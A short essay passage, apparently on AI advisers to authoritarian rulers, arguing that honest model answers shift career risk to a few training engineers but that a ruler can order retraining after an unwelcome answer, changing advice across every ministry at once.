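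The engineers who train the model do have careers to protect. In 1959 every honest official took a risk each time he sent in a report. With an AI adviser, a few engineers take most of the risk when they decide how to train it, and its answers can then contradict the ruler thousands of times. This is a great improvement if he leaves the engineers alone, but he can order them to retrain the model after the first unwelcome answer, and the advice will then change in every ministry at once.
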